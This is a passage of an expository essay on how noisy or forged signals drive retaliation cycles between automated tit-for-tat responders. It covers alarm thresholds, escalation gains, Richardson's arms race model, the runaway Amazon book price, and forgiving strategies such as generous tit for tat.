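A neighbour might accept that two low thresholds are bad for both flats and still want a low one for safety. Suppose that, in the original positions, a suspicious neighbour sets the alarm at 58 decibels and a trusting one sets it at 62. The general formula gives a cooperation rate of 46% for the suspicious neighbour and 54% for the trusting one. The suspicious neighbour does score higher, averaging 2.44 points to the trusting neighbour's 2.06.

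A neighbour who sets their alarm at 58 decibels instead of 62 scores fewer points, whichever of the two thresholds their partner uses. Against a partner whose alarm is at 62, a neighbour scores 2.86 with a threshold of 62 and 2.44 with a threshold of 58. Against a partner whose alarm is at 58, the scores are 2.06 and 1.36. The higher threshold is therefore better even for a neighbour who cares only about their own points.

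Wolfe and Plotkin explain why in a slightly simpler game, where cooperating costs a player c and gives the other side a larger benefit b (c here is a cost, not a share of cooperation). They define a player's reciprocity as p − q, the difference that the other side's last move makes to the player's chance of cooperating. Each extra act of cooperation costs c and returns, on average, b times the partner's reciprocity, so a player gains by cooperating more whenever the partner's reciprocity is greater than c/b. A tit-for-tat partner with a faulty sensor has a reciprocity of 1 − α − β, which is 0.82 for thresholds of either 58 or 62 decibels. A player would therefore gain by cooperating more with that partner if c were less than 82% of b.

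The result depends on the partner answering cooperation with cooperation. A partner who always defects has a reciprocity of zero, so every extra cooperative move towards that partner is wasted. Any argument for a low threshold has to start with partners of this kind.

### What the alarm log looks like

Even a sensor with a low false alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms if real defections are rare. Ignoring this is the base-rate fallacy, which Axelsson introduces with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do.

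The same arithmetic applies to a neighbour who plays quietly except for a party one evening in a thousand. Suppose the microphone errs 1% of the time in each direction. In 100,000 evenings there will be about 100 parties, and the microphone will detect 99 of them. It will also wrongly register 999 of the 99,900 quiet evenings as loud, so 91% of its 1,098 alarms will be false.

Axelsson considered a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and is attacked twice a day, with each attack leaving traces in about ten records. If the detector raised one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine, even if it caught every attack. He expected a security officer to learn to ignore such a system. An automated tit-for-tat program would retaliate after every alarm, including the roughly 98% that were false.

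Those answers change the base rate. The calculation for the party-goer assumes that the neighbour never hits back. If the neighbour has a tit-for-tat device too, each false alarm leads to real loud evenings, which both microphones go on to register, mostly correctly. In the long run, with no parties at all, false alarms make up a share c · α of all readings, and correct alarms a share (1 − c)(1 − β). Substituting c = β/(α + β), the proportion of alarms that are false comes to

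αβ / (αβ + α(1 − β)) = β

so it equals the miss rate and does not depend on α at all. With the threshold at 58 decibels and the microphones in their original positions, about 98% of alarms are correct in the long run, while the neighbours play quietly on only 13% of evenings. Under purely negative noise, every alarm is correct once mutual defection has set in.

An engineer who checked each alarm against what the neighbour actually did would therefore conclude that the microphone worked very well and that the neighbour was to blame for the feud. The microphone's fault shows up only on quiet evenings, when it gives a false alarm nearly one time in six, and by the time the engineer investigates, few evenings are quiet.

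## When does retaliation grow or spread instead of merely repeating?

Retaliation can grow only where responses can vary in size, as with tariffs, fines and troop movements. Whether it grows then depends on how strongly each party responds. When there are more than two parties, retaliation can also spread.

### The size of each reply

Suppose two countries answer each other's trade barriers automatically. Each has a program that estimates what the other's latest barrier costs its own exporters, and imposes a barrier in return that lasts for one round. The gain, k, is the size of the reply divided by the perceived size of the act. Suppose also that the programs always overestimate, and that this steady misreading adds an amount b to every reply. If xₙ is the cost of the nth barrier, then

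xₙ₊₁ = k · xₙ + b

The table shows what happens if neither country has any barrier at the start and b is $1 million. Costs are in millions of dollars.

| Gain (k) | 1st reply | 5th reply | 10th reply | 20th reply | 50th reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | 1,164 |

With a gain k below 1, the replies settle at b/(1 − k), the size x at which k · x + b = x. With a gain of 1, each program returns what it received plus the misreading, so the barriers grow by b with every reply. With a gain above 1, the barriers grow without limit, and a single false alarm is enough to cause this even if every later reading is perfect.

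In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod suggested returning only nine tenths of a tit for a tat, a gain of 0.9, so that feuds would die down but cheating would still be punished. This works well against a single false alarm. If a program wrongly detects a $10 million barrier and makes no further errors, the tenth reply is worth $3.5 million. It works less well against a steady misreading, which a gain of 0.9 multiplies by ten. A gain of 0.5 would only double the misreading, but would also halve the penalty for cheating.

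Axelrod also advised responding quickly. If a superpower lets small violations of an arms agreement pile up, it may eventually need a response so large that it provokes further trouble.

When two responders have different gains, the feud grows if the product of their gains is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Suppose A's gain is 1.5 and B's is 0.6. A answers an act of 10 with 15, B answers that with 9, and A answers that with 13.5. Each full exchange multiplies the size of the acts by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the feud fades even though A always hits back harder. If B's gain were 0.7, the product would be 1.05 and the feud would grow.

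### Richardson's arms race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, found the same condition when he tried to describe the causes of war mathematically. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out his two equations. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with k and b, they are

dx/dt = r₁ · y − f₁ · x + h₁

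dy/dt = r₂ · x − f₂ · y + h₂

where x and y are the two countries' levels of arms. Each country builds faster the more arms the other has (r, for reaction) and slower the more it has already (f, for fatigue). The constant h stands for grievances, which make a country arm even when the other has nothing.

If y stayed fixed, x would settle at (r₁/f₁) · y + h₁/f₁, so r₁/f₁ acts as the gain and h₁/f₁ as the steady misreading. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give the condition for a stable balance as f₁f₂ > r₁r₂, which means that the product of the gains is below 1. A country with a grievance and a country with a biased sensor behave identically in this model, which may be why Richardson suspected that people often mistook defensiveness for aggression.

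When the product is above 1, the balance point becomes a tipping point. Richardson tested this on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before the First World War. He treated trade between the two alliances as cooperation that offset military spending, and estimated that this goodwill could offset about £195 million a year. The four powers spent £199 million in 1909. From that year, their spending above £195 million was roughly £4 million, £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million in successive years, doubling or slightly more each time. According to his equations, budgets would have fallen if the 1909 total had been only £5 million lower.

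A straight line through four points is weak evidence for that conclusion. Smith points out that exponential growth could equally come from pressures inside each country, such as a military industry, or from both countries reacting to a third country. He reports that most surveys of later attempts to fit the equations find limited evidence that they stay stable over time. India and Pakistan looked like a better case from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That assumption weakens them as a theory of governments, but it fits an automated responder rather well.

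Richardson also considered countries that react to the gap between the other side's arms and their own. If the reaction to the gap is K, the gain becomes K/(K + f), which is always below 1, so no arms race can start. He concluded that this version doesn't adequately describe nations, because arms races do happen. But someone designing an automated responder would want this property.

Slow reactions can destabilize even a pair whose gains are safe. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) calculated the longest delay at which the balance stays stable, and found that an earlier estimate was three times too high. For two identical countries, the limit is π/(2(f + r)). If f is 1 a year and r is 0.9, that is about ten months. With longer delays, the levels of arms swing up and down instead of settling. Faria and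 Martynyuk conclude that past some reaction time, peace is impossible even if both sides want it.

This claim is too strong as a general rule, because in the model each country also reacts late to its own arms. If the delay affected only its reaction to the other side's arms, a pair whose gains multiply to less than 1 would settle down however long the delay.

### Why people return more than they received

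A designer can set a program's gain, but people who mean to return exactly what they got may still have a gain above 1. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Two Eyes for an Eye* with six pairs of volunteers. A motor first pressed on one person's left index finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram letter. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds. The experimenters told each person to apply the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force still rose by an average of 38% per turn, and by 3.2 newtons over eight turns. The increase was significant in every pair.

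To find out why, Shergill and colleagues tested another twelve people alone. A motor pressed on each volunteer's left finger, and the volunteer then tried to reproduce the force by pressing with the right finger or by moving a joystick that controlled the motor. They were much more accurate with the joystick but pressed too hard with the finger, which suggests that a force feels weaker to the person producing it. The brain predicts the sensation and subtracts part of it, so both members of a pair could truthfully say that the other had pressed harder.

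Shergill and colleagues plotted the force people returned against the force they received. The line was 49% steeper when people pressed directly than when they used a joystick, and its intercept was 0.53 newtons higher. The slope corresponds to k in the formula for growing retaliation, and the intercept to b.

The experiment tested only six pairs, but *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* (2018) describes the solo test's contrast between finger and joystick as a consistent finding across several studies.

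Aiming to return nine tenths of the force received would not have stopped the escalation in these pairs. A person whose attempts at an equal reply come out 38% too strong would still return about 124% of what they received. If both people overshot by that much, they would have to aim below about 72% for the force to stop rising. A program that controls its output through a calibrated motor is more like a person using the joystick than one pressing with a finger, and does not overshoot in this way unless somebody builds that in.

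People can also reply too strongly for reasons other than misjudged force. *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (Keysar and colleagues, 2008) reports five experiments with a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum of money with another. According to Krakovsky's *How Conflicts Escalate*, some dictators started with $100 and gave part of it away, while others started with nothing and took part of their partner's $100. People judged a dictator who gave them $50 as more generous than one who took $30 from them, although the second left them with $70.

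When the players swapped roles, those who had received a gift returned about as much as they got, but those who had lost money to a taker were more selfish in return, even when the final split was identical. Krakovsky reports that the selfishness grew with each further swap and that takers did not realise how greedy they seemed.

In these experiments the gain was about 1 for favours and above 1 for harms, and whether an act counted as a harm depended on how it was presented. This asymmetry makes a feud hard to undo, because giving back what one took doesn't cancel the taking. Retaliation could not grow past $100, the most anyone could take.

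### The $23 million book about flies

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs, with no ceiling set, pushed the price of a book above $1 million. Michael Eisen describes the case in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A member of his biology laboratory went to buy a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* and found used copies on Amazon from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page and found that once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

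The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so both prices rose by 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. At 27% a day, bordeebook's price would take about seven weeks to climb back to its peak.

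The two sellers' prices fed back on each other, but neither seller was punishing the other. A higher price does a competitor no harm. Profnath probably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own a copy and set its price high enough to buy profnath's if an order came in. Each rule was reasonable on its own. Two programs built to punish each other would have behaved in the same way with the same multipliers, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on motives.

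It also shows the limits of one-sided moderation. Profnath always responded with a price slightly below bordeebook's, much as Axelrod recommended answering with slightly less, yet the price peaked at more than 100,000 times its final level. To stop the climb through its multiplier alone, profnath would have had to charge less than 79% of bordeebook's price. A maximum price in either program would also have stopped it, and Eisen remarks that neither had such a sanity check.

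### When there are more than two parties

Smith notes that three countries can be in an unstable arms race even though each pair would be stable alone. Suppose each country has a gain of 0.6, meaning it replies with 0.6 times the sum of the others' last acts. Two countries that each start with an act of 10 will answer with 6 and then 3.6. If three countries each start with 10, each faces a total of 20 and answers with 12, then 14.4. With n equal parties, replies die down only if the gain is below 1/(n − 1), which is 1 for two parties, 0.5 for three and 0.1 for eleven.

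Retaliation can also spread when there are only two moves, if players respond to one partner's defection by defecting against the next. Michihiro Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, considered a community whose members meet a random partner each round, can't recognise one another and know only what has happened to them personally. A member who has been cheated can't find the cheat again. But everyone can follow a rule: cooperate until a partner defects, then defect against everybody for good. Defection then spreads from partner to partner until it comes back to the cheat.

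Kandori showed that this threat can keep a whole community cooperating if its members are patient enough. But a victim might prefer to go on cooperating to slow the spread, so the threat is credible only if cooperating with defectors harms the victim enough to outweigh that benefit.

The rule treats cheating and mistakes the same way. A member still cooperates after a round only if they cooperated before it and met another cooperator, so the cooperating share of the community is roughly squared each round. In a community of 1,000, one false alarm leaves about a third of the members cooperating after ten rounds and none after thirteen or fourteen. Larger communities hardly last longer once the spread has begun. In a community of a million, every member would be defecting after about 24 rounds.

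Larger communities also make their first mistake sooner. If each member misreads one cooperative move in a million, someone in a community of 1,000 raises a false alarm once every 1,000 rounds on average, compared with once every 500,000 rounds for a single pair.

Tit for tat spreads defection much less in the same community, because players answer each defection only once. A single false alarm passes from player to player, but only one person defects in any round. Under Kandori's rule, a defector keeps defecting and also converts their partner, so one defection leads to two in the next round, then four. This doubling is like a gain of 2, except that the number of defectors grows instead of the size of each reply.

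In the main version of the model in Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), everyone sees the same random public signal each round, and all players return to cooperation when it takes certain values. Ellison showed that such a community can remain close to full cooperation when mistakes are rare, even though punishment is contagious.

Suppose the signal triggers a fresh start once every 100 rounds on average. The community of 1,000 with a false alarm every 1,000 rounds would then spend about 9% of its time in breakdown. With sensors ten times as accurate, it would spend about 1%. Better sensors therefore bring a lasting improvement here, which they don't between two tit-for-tat players. If fresh starts came too often, a cheat would have little to fear. Everyone must also start afresh at the same time, because a player who forgave alone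 would soon meet another defector and start defecting again.

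## How much forgiveness ends the cycle without inviting exploitation?

Two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating after a false alarm because each answers every defection. In a pair, unlike in a larger group, one player can end the feud by sometimes letting a defection pass. A partner who notices this may start defecting on purpose, but Molander showed that a player can be generous enough to restore cooperation without exposing itself to exploitation.

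His remedy, now usually called generous tit for tat, always cooperates after a signal of cooperation. After a signal of defection, it still cooperates with a fixed probability g, its generosity. Plain tit for tat has a g of 0, and a player with a g of 1 always cooperates.

### The most a player can safely forgive

Suppose B plays generous tit for tat in a long game and, for now, nobody makes errors. A has been cooperating and earning R each round. How large can g be before A does better by defecting?

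If A defects once, A earns T instead of R in that round, a gain of T − R. B retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − g. If A has gone back to cooperating by then, the retaliation costs A the difference between R and S. The defection therefore doesn't pay as long as

T − R ≤ (1 − g)(R − S), which means g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S)

A could also defect in every round. B would then cooperate with probability g each time, so A would average gT + (1 − g)P. This is no better than R as long as

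g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P)

B has to satisfy both conditions, so the most B can safely forgive is the smaller of the two limits:

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first limit is 1/3 and the second is 1/2, so B can forgive one defection in three. A can't get around this limit with a more elaborate plan, because B reacts only to A's last move. A's best plan is therefore to cooperate every time, defect every time or alternate between the two, and alternating repeats the single defection. When g is exactly 1/3, a player who alternates averages 3 points, the same as one who always cooperates.

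The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints Molander's formula but mistakenly says that with these payoffs the rule forgives 25% of defections. The formula gives 1/3, as do *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) and *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Grim, 1996).

The limit on forgiveness depends heavily on the payoffs. Herrera and Kydd ran a tournament with payoffs of 6, 5, 2 and 1, where a player gains 1 point by defecting and loses 4 when the other player retaliates. With these payoffs, Molander's formula puts the limit at 75% of defections. The tournament's version of generous tit for tat forgave only 5%, so its scores are a poor guide to how well a more generous strategy could do.

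The first limit is lower when the game may end before the retaliation comes. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the limit is 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)). With the usual payoffs, that is 30% when the expected length is 20 rounds and zero when it is three.

### What generosity does to a feud

Generosity changes how often a player cooperates after each kind of move. After a cooperative move, a generous player defects only if it misreads the move and then doesn't forgive, so it cooperates with probability p = 1 − α(1 − g). After a defection, it cooperates if it misses the defection or if it reads it correctly and forgives, which gives q = β + (1 − β)g. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, shows that a player who reacts only to the other side's last move cooperates with its own copy at the long-run rate q/(1 − p + q). Substituting p and q gives

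c = (β + (1 − β)g) / (α(1 − g) + β + (1 − β)g)

When g is zero, this is the earlier formula β/(α + β). The formula also shows that generosity works because forgiving a defection has the same effect on play as failing to notice it, and missed defections end feuds. If players forgive a third of defections (g = 1/3) and all readings are correct, a feud lasts three defections on average.

The table shows the long-run results when 1% of cooperative moves look like defections.

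| Generosity (g) | Cooperation, misses also 1% | Points a round | Cooperation, no misses | Points a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 86% | 2.84 | 84% | 2.81 |
| 10% | 92% | 2.92 | 92% | 2.91 |
| 1/3 | 98% | 2.98 | 98% | 2.98 |

Forgiving even one defection in twenty recovers most of the loss. Whether the sensor ever misses a defection also matters much less, because players no longer depend on misses to end the cycle. Better sensors again bring a lasting gain. With a g of 1/3, players defect on about 2α of their moves when errors are rare, so cutting the sensor's error rate to a tenth cuts defections to about a tenth.

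Noise reduces how much a player can safely forgive, because it weakens the threat of punishment. The other side misses some defections and punishes some cooperation. If both error rates equal ε and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit on forgiveness is 1 − 2/(3 − 5ε), by the same reasoning as before. A player can then safely forgive up to 32% of defections at an error rate of 1%, 27% at 5% and 20% at 10%. At 20% the limit reaches zero, and beyond that even plain tit for tat fails to deter cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise supports generosity only at low levels of error. It cites a simulation by Kollock in which stingy strategies did better than forgiving ones at high levels, but adds that other researchers considered the strategies he selected unrepresentative.

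The neighbours with the low alarm threshold have this problem. With the threshold at 58 decibels, each can safely forgive about 23% of loud evenings, which raises the share of quiet evenings from 13% to 68%. At 62 decibels, each can forgive only 19%, but the share rises from 87% to 95%. Forgiveness therefore makes up for only part of the damage from a badly set threshold.

Molander's limit of 1/3 also seems to matter in populations where successful rules spread. Grim repeated a 1992 simulation by Nowak and Sigmund with 121 rules, all of which made some errors. A rule that defected almost constantly took the lead, then lost it to one close to tit for tat. Rules that forgave 10%, 20% and finally 30% of defections then took over in turn. The process stopped at 30%, the available rate closest to 1/3.

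The result changed when Grim put the players on a grid where they met only their neighbours and copied the most successful one. The best rule there forgave two thirds of defections, twice Molander's limit. A likely reason is that neighbours who copy one another soon play alike, so a cheat mostly meets other cheats. In Grim's first runs, on a small grid, a rule that forgave only 10% of defections usually won, because many rules died out in the first few generations.

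Generous tit for tat has two weaknesses even within the limit. It keeps forgiving players who will never reform. When g is 1/3, a constant defector earns 2.33 points a round, while generous tit for tat earns only 0.67. It also relies on chance, which Yi and colleagues consider a drawback in public policy, where decisions by lottery are unpopular.

### Following one false signal through other rules

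Several other rules don't use randomness. In the next table, both players use the same rule. A misreads B's cooperation in round 2 as a defection, and all later readings are correct. Each cell gives A's move, then B's.

| Rule | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Tit for two tats | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Contrite tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
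| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| Cooperate After Mutual Punishment | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Don't Look Back in Anger | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |

Tit for two tats defects only after reading two defections in a row, so one false alarm has no effect. Even if A misreads B twice in a row, A defects once and B does not retaliate. But four false alarms in a row are enough to cause permanent mutual defection. If they fall in rounds 2 to 5, A defects in rounds 4, 5 and 6, and B starts to retaliate in round 6. That retaliation and the last false alarm make A defect again in round 7. From round 8 onwards, both keep defecting because each has seen two real defections in a row. If errors are independent and occur 1% of the time, four in a row are extremely rare. But errors with a lasting cause, such as a lorry idling outside, are not independent, and a fast device can easily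 make four in a row before the lorry leaves.

#### Contrition

Contrite tit for tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, is meant to distinguish justified defections from unjustified ones. Each player starts in good standing, and cooperating keeps or restores it. A player who defects falls into bad standing unless it was in good standing and the other player wasn't. A player using the strategy defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is in bad standing.

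Contrition works very well for implementation errors. Suppose B means to cooperate in round 2 but defects by mistake. Both players see the defection, so both put B in bad standing. A defects in round 3 to punish B, who accepts this and cooperates. That restores B's good standing, and B doesn't retaliate because A's defection was justified. Both cooperate from round 4. According to Wu and Axelrod, contrition restores cooperation even more effectively than generosity when the other players have also adapted to this kind of noise.

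If A misreads B's move, the players disagree about who is to blame. A believes B defected and punishes B in round 3. B knows it cooperated, so it sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in round 4. A considers its own defection a just punishment, so it sees B's retaliation as a new offence. Herrera and Kydd show that the players then take turns defecting, as tit-for-tat players do, each believing it has been in good standing throughout.

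A second false alarm can make things worse. Suppose B misreads A's cooperation in round 4 as another defection. Both players then defect in round 5 because each treats the other as the offender. Neither owes the other cooperation by its own record, so both keep defecting until one misreads a defection as cooperation.

Perception errors also defeat a rule that Yi and colleagues found by searching all 65,536 deterministic rules that look back two rounds. They looked for rules that restore cooperation with their own copies, take advantage of players who always cooperate, and never let a partner exploit them repeatedly. Only four passed, and they differed only in how they handled simultaneous mistakes. Under the one they chose, a player follows tit for tat until it notices its own mistake. It then does the opposite of the other player's last move until cooperation returns or the other player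 has taken advantage of it twice in a row. If one of two such players slips, both are cooperating again by the third round. But a player who misreads its partner doesn't notice a mistake of its own, so a false alarm leads to the usual alternating retaliation.

#### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a good payoff (T or R) and switches after a bad one (P or S), regardless of who was to blame. If A misreads B's cooperation as defection, A records a payoff of S and switches to defection. In round 3 A earns T and B earns S, so A keeps defecting and B switches to defection. Both earn P in round 4 and return to cooperation. Boerlijst and colleagues give the same sequence as evidence that the rule copes with perception errors. Because of the mistake, the two players earn five fewer points in total.

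This rule's weakness is that it cooperates with a constant defector every second round. The defector alternates between earning T and P, which averages 3 points with the usual payoffs, as much as it would earn from mutual cooperation. Boerlijst and colleagues found that the rule can resist invasion only if T + δP is less than R + δR. With the usual payoffs, this condition fails in any game that might stop.

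#### Herrera and Kydd's two rules

Herrera and Kydd designed two rules for players who disagree about the past. Under one of them, Cooperate After Mutual Punishment, a player retaliates only after cooperating while the other side defected. After both sides defect, the player cooperates, hoping the other side will too.

This does nothing about alternating retaliation, in which the players never defect in the same round. Herrera and Kydd acknowledge the problem and note that more noise can end the cycle. Only some kinds of noise do, however. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect in the same round and then go back to cooperating. A false alarm doesn't help, because the player who has just defected will cooperate next whatever its sensor reports. With a sensor that gives false alarms but never misses a defection, the two players alternate permanently and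 average 2.5 points each, still much better than the 1 point that tit for tat would earn them.

Don't Look Back in Anger adds a way to end alternating retaliation. A player retaliates after being exploited or after two defections in a row, with two exceptions. It cooperates if both sides have defected for two rounds running, or if it exploited the other side in one round and the other side exploited it in the next, which it treats as even. After a false alarm, A defects in round 3 and B in round 4. A has now earned T and then S, so it does not retaliate, and both cooperate in round 5 without either having to admit fault or know who started it.

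### What a cheat can earn

Each of these rules gives up some protection against cheats, but they are open to different kinds of cheating. The next table shows a cheat's average payoff per round against each rule in a long game without errors. An honest partner would earn 3 per round.

| Rule | Always defecting | Alternating defection and cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Generous tit for tat (g = 1/3) | 2.33 | 3.00 |
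| Tit for two tats | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Contrite tit for tat | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Cooperate After Mutual Punishment | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Don't Look Back in Anger | 2.33 | 3.25 |

Tit for two tats quickly stops cooperating with a constant defector, but a player that alternates between cooperation and defection never defects twice in a row, so it never triggers retaliation. Tit for two tats can also score less than a partner that isn't designed to exploit it. Yi and colleagues found that it can get stuck in a four-round cycle with win-stay, lose-shift, averaging 1.5 points per round while its partner averages 2.75.

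In the usual game, Don't Look Back in Anger also rewards alternation, and a cheat who repeatedly defects twice and then cooperates once does slightly better, averaging 3.33 points a round. With the payoffs that Herrera and Kydd used, alternating would earn 4.5 points a round and the other plan 4.33, both less than the 5 for honest cooperation. Their rule is therefore safe against these cheats in the game they tested but not in the usual one, where defection is more tempting and retaliation hurts the cheat less.

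### Telling accident from intention

All the rules so far apply the same test to every partner. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, wrote a program that instead learns how its partner usually behaves. They took the idea from a British officer's story about the First World War. British and German soldiers were standing outside their trenches when a salvo of shells arrived. It did no damage, but the British began to swear at the Germans. A German soldier shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the apology was convincing because it fitted the way the German infantry had behaved until then.

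The Derived Belief Strategy is a program that sorts each round into one of four situations, according to what the two players did in the round before. Its initial model of the partner is tit for tat. If the partner reacts to a situation in the same way several times in a row, the program treats that reaction as a fixed rule. It then looks ahead to find the moves that would score best against a partner who follows those rules.

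When the partner breaks a rule, the program keeps the rule for the time being and starts counting violations. If the partner returns to its usual behaviour, the count resets to zero. If the count exceeds a threshold (four in the most successful version), the program treats the partner's policy as changed and begins to learn the new one.

Suppose A uses this program, B plays tit for tat, and the program wrongly records a defection by B after a long spell of cooperation. The program still predicts that B will cooperate as long as A does, so A cooperates. B does too, and the count soon returns to zero without the false alarm causing any retaliation.

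A simpler program might keep a running average of how often the partner cooperates, giving more weight to recent moves. Au and Nau explain that this goes wrong when several errors fall close together. In a 200-round game with a 10% error rate, the chance of at least two errors in a row is 84%. The chance of at least four in a row is only 1.8%, which helps explain why a threshold of four worked well.

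Au and Nau tested the program in a 2005 tournament, where it did better than any other entry that had no accomplices feeding it points. The errors were implementation errors, but the organisers did not tell players when their own moves had gone wrong, so a player could believe it had cooperated while its partner correctly saw it defect. The two sides then disagreed about what had happened, as they do after a perception error. This makes the result more relevant to faulty sensors than the type of error suggests.

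A partner who really turns hostile can defect several times before the program reacts. Au and Nau accept this delay because they found it hard to restore cooperation after mutual defection had set in. In *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (2006), they contrast this planned tolerance with generous tit for tat, which forgives at random. But the program needs a predictable partner. Generous tit for tat, for example, has no fixed reaction to a defection, so the program can't determine whether a particular retaliation is an accident.

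### When only one side forgives

So far both players have used the same remedy, but a player usually can't choose its partner's rule. Sigmund gives a formula for two players with different reactions. If one player's reactions are p and q, and the other's are p′ and q′, the first player's long-run rate of cooperation is

(q + (p − q)q′) / (1 − (p − q)(p′ − q′))

One forgiving player is enough to end the cycle. Suppose A forgives a third of defections, B plays plain tit for tat, and both misread 1% of moves in each direction. A then cooperates 96% of the time and B 95%. A earns 2.93 points a round and B earns 2.98, whereas each would earn 2.25 without A's forgiveness. If the only errors are false alarms, the scores are the same, but without forgiveness each player would earn only 1 point.

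B does slightly better than A, whose generosity ended the cycle, and B would gain almost nothing by becoming generous as well. But A would lose far more by going back to plain tit for tat than the small amount by which it trails B.

Tit for two tats and Don't Look Back in Anger can also end a feud with a tit-for-tat partner on their own, but the other rules can't be relied on to. Contrite tit for tat recovers from its own errors, but if its partner errs, the two start alternating defections. Cooperate After Mutual Punishment also alternates with a tit-for-tat partner. After win-stay, lose-shift misreads a tit-for-tat partner, the two get stuck in a three-round cycle in which each averages 2 points, less than the 2.5 that two tit-for-tat players get from alternating. Win-stay, lose-shift defects again after a successful defection, which only works if the partner cooperates after a round of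 mutual defection, and tit for tat defects instead.

Forgiving a constant defector only loses points. At the same error rates, a player who forgives a third of defections earns 0.66 points a round against such a partner, while plain tit for tat earns 0.99. That loss of 0.33 is about half of what the player would gain by forgiving a tit-for-tat partner. A player who is sure its partner is one of these two types should therefore forgive if it thinks the chance of tit for tat is more than about one in three.

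## What can a forged signal do that random noise cannot?

Forgiveness works well against random errors because they seldom come at the worst moment, and a later one may undo an earlier one. A forger chooses the moment, the player to deceive and the direction of the error. The upstairs tenant with the loudspeaker can therefore do in two evenings what random errors would take thousands of years to do, if the only errors were false alarms on one in every million quiet evenings.

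### Two forged signals

Suppose both neighbours' devices play tit for tat and their microphones make no errors of their own, but the tenant can fool A's microphone.

| Round | A's move | B's move | What the tenant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | Nothing |
| 2 | C | C | Makes A read B's C as a D |
| 3 | D | C | Makes A read B's C as a D |
| 4 | D | D | Nothing |
| 5 | D | D | Nothing |

If the tenant had stopped after round 2, A and B would have taken turns defecting for the rest of the game, much as two internet servers can keep answering each other's error messages after one packet with a forged return address. The forgery in round 3 makes both players defect in every round from then on, without any further forged signals.

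During alternating retaliation, a forged signal does further damage only if it misreports the move of the player who is cooperating. If the tenant skipped round 3 and fooled A in round 4 instead, nothing would change, because B would really be defecting by then. A tenant who could fool both microphones at once would need only one evening to do the same damage.

The feud can end only when a sensor misses a defection, so more accurate sensors make it last longer. If each neighbour's microphone misses one loud evening in a million, the first miss will come after about 500,000 evenings on average.

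Rules that ignore isolated errors fare better, but they rely on long runs of errors being rare. A forger can produce a run on purpose. If two players both use tit for two tats, a forger who can fool both sides can make mutual defection permanent in two rounds. Au and Nau's program keeps its model of the partner through four violations in a row, so a forger has to fake five in a row to make the program drop that model.

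A cheat forges the opposite signal, making defection look like cooperation. A player who could do this every round would earn 5 points a round from a tit-for-tat partner, who would keep cooperating and earn nothing.

### What forgiveness buys

Suppose a forger makes a share s of cooperative moves look like defections, and both players forgive a third of the defections they read (g = 1/3). If there are no other errors, the earlier formula for cooperation simplifies to 1/(1 + 2s). The points in the table apply to a forger who picks moves at random.

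| Cooperative moves forged (s) | Long-run cooperation | Points a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 2.98 |
| 10% | 83% | 2.81 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.25 |
| 100% | 33% | 1.89 |

With plain tit for tat, every row would show no cooperation and 1 point.

The formula contains 2s because each forged signal now causes two defections on average, instead of an endless series. The forger can no longer increase that number by timing the signals well. If the forger stops, the players are cooperating on more than 90% of moves within five rounds, even after a spell in which every cooperative move looked like a defection. Forgiveness therefore forces the forger to keep forging signals to cause more defections, but it doesn't stop a forger who can do that.

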